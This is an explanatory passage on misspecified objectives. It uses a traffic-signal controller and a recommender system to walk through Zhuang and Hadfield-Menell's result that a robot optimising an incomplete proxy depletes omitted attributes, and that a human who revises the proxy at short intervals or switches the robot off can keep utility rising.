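| Losses in welfare only | The same, plus how well off they were at the start | It counts people's losses but ignores their gains |

Suppose the city has been running Extreme and wants a new controller to improve on it. Moving to Mild would make drivers 3 worse off and pedestrians 11 better off. The move would raise a reward that adds up everyone's welfare, but lower one that counts only losses, because that reward includes the drivers' 3 and leaves out the pedestrians' 11. A controller trained on losses alone would therefore favour keeping Extreme. As with a harmful base policy, people who are badly off at the start tend to stay that way.

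### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a model to show how a robot pursuing an incomplete objective depletes whatever the objective omits. They also studied a version in which the human designer can revise the objective. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This can work because, as they showed, a small rise in a well-chosen proxy also raises utility. The human can keep utility rising by updating the proxy whenever different attributes start to bring the most utility per unit of allowance. As before, this requires correctly valued attributes, smooth functions, diminishing returns and an efficient robot. The intervals between updates must also be short enough.

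In the recommender example, a designer rewards revenue and engagement. If she checks when each has reached 5, utility will be at its maximum and she can switch the robot off. If she checks later, utility will have fallen, but she can recover the loss by rewarding diversity and well-being for a while. She could reverse even a large loss in this example, but serious damage to a patient's health might be permanent.

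She can wait longer if the robot leaves every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. Then, if the proxy values its own attributes correctly, any increase in the proxy raises utility by the same amount. The table shows three such proxies in turn, each trained to its limit.

| Proxy counts | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
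| Revenue and engagement | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 3.74 | 5 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy here includes at most two attributes, yet the robot reaches the best possible state. But it can keep diversity and well-being unchanged only if it can measure them.

The human in this model knows what she values and can see how much of it is left, but she can't fit everything into one proxy. A city that has never thought of pedestrians has a different problem, and monthly inspections of the junction won't solve it if the inspectors look only at the traffic. Regular updates help such a city only if pedestrians can tell the city how long they have been waiting.
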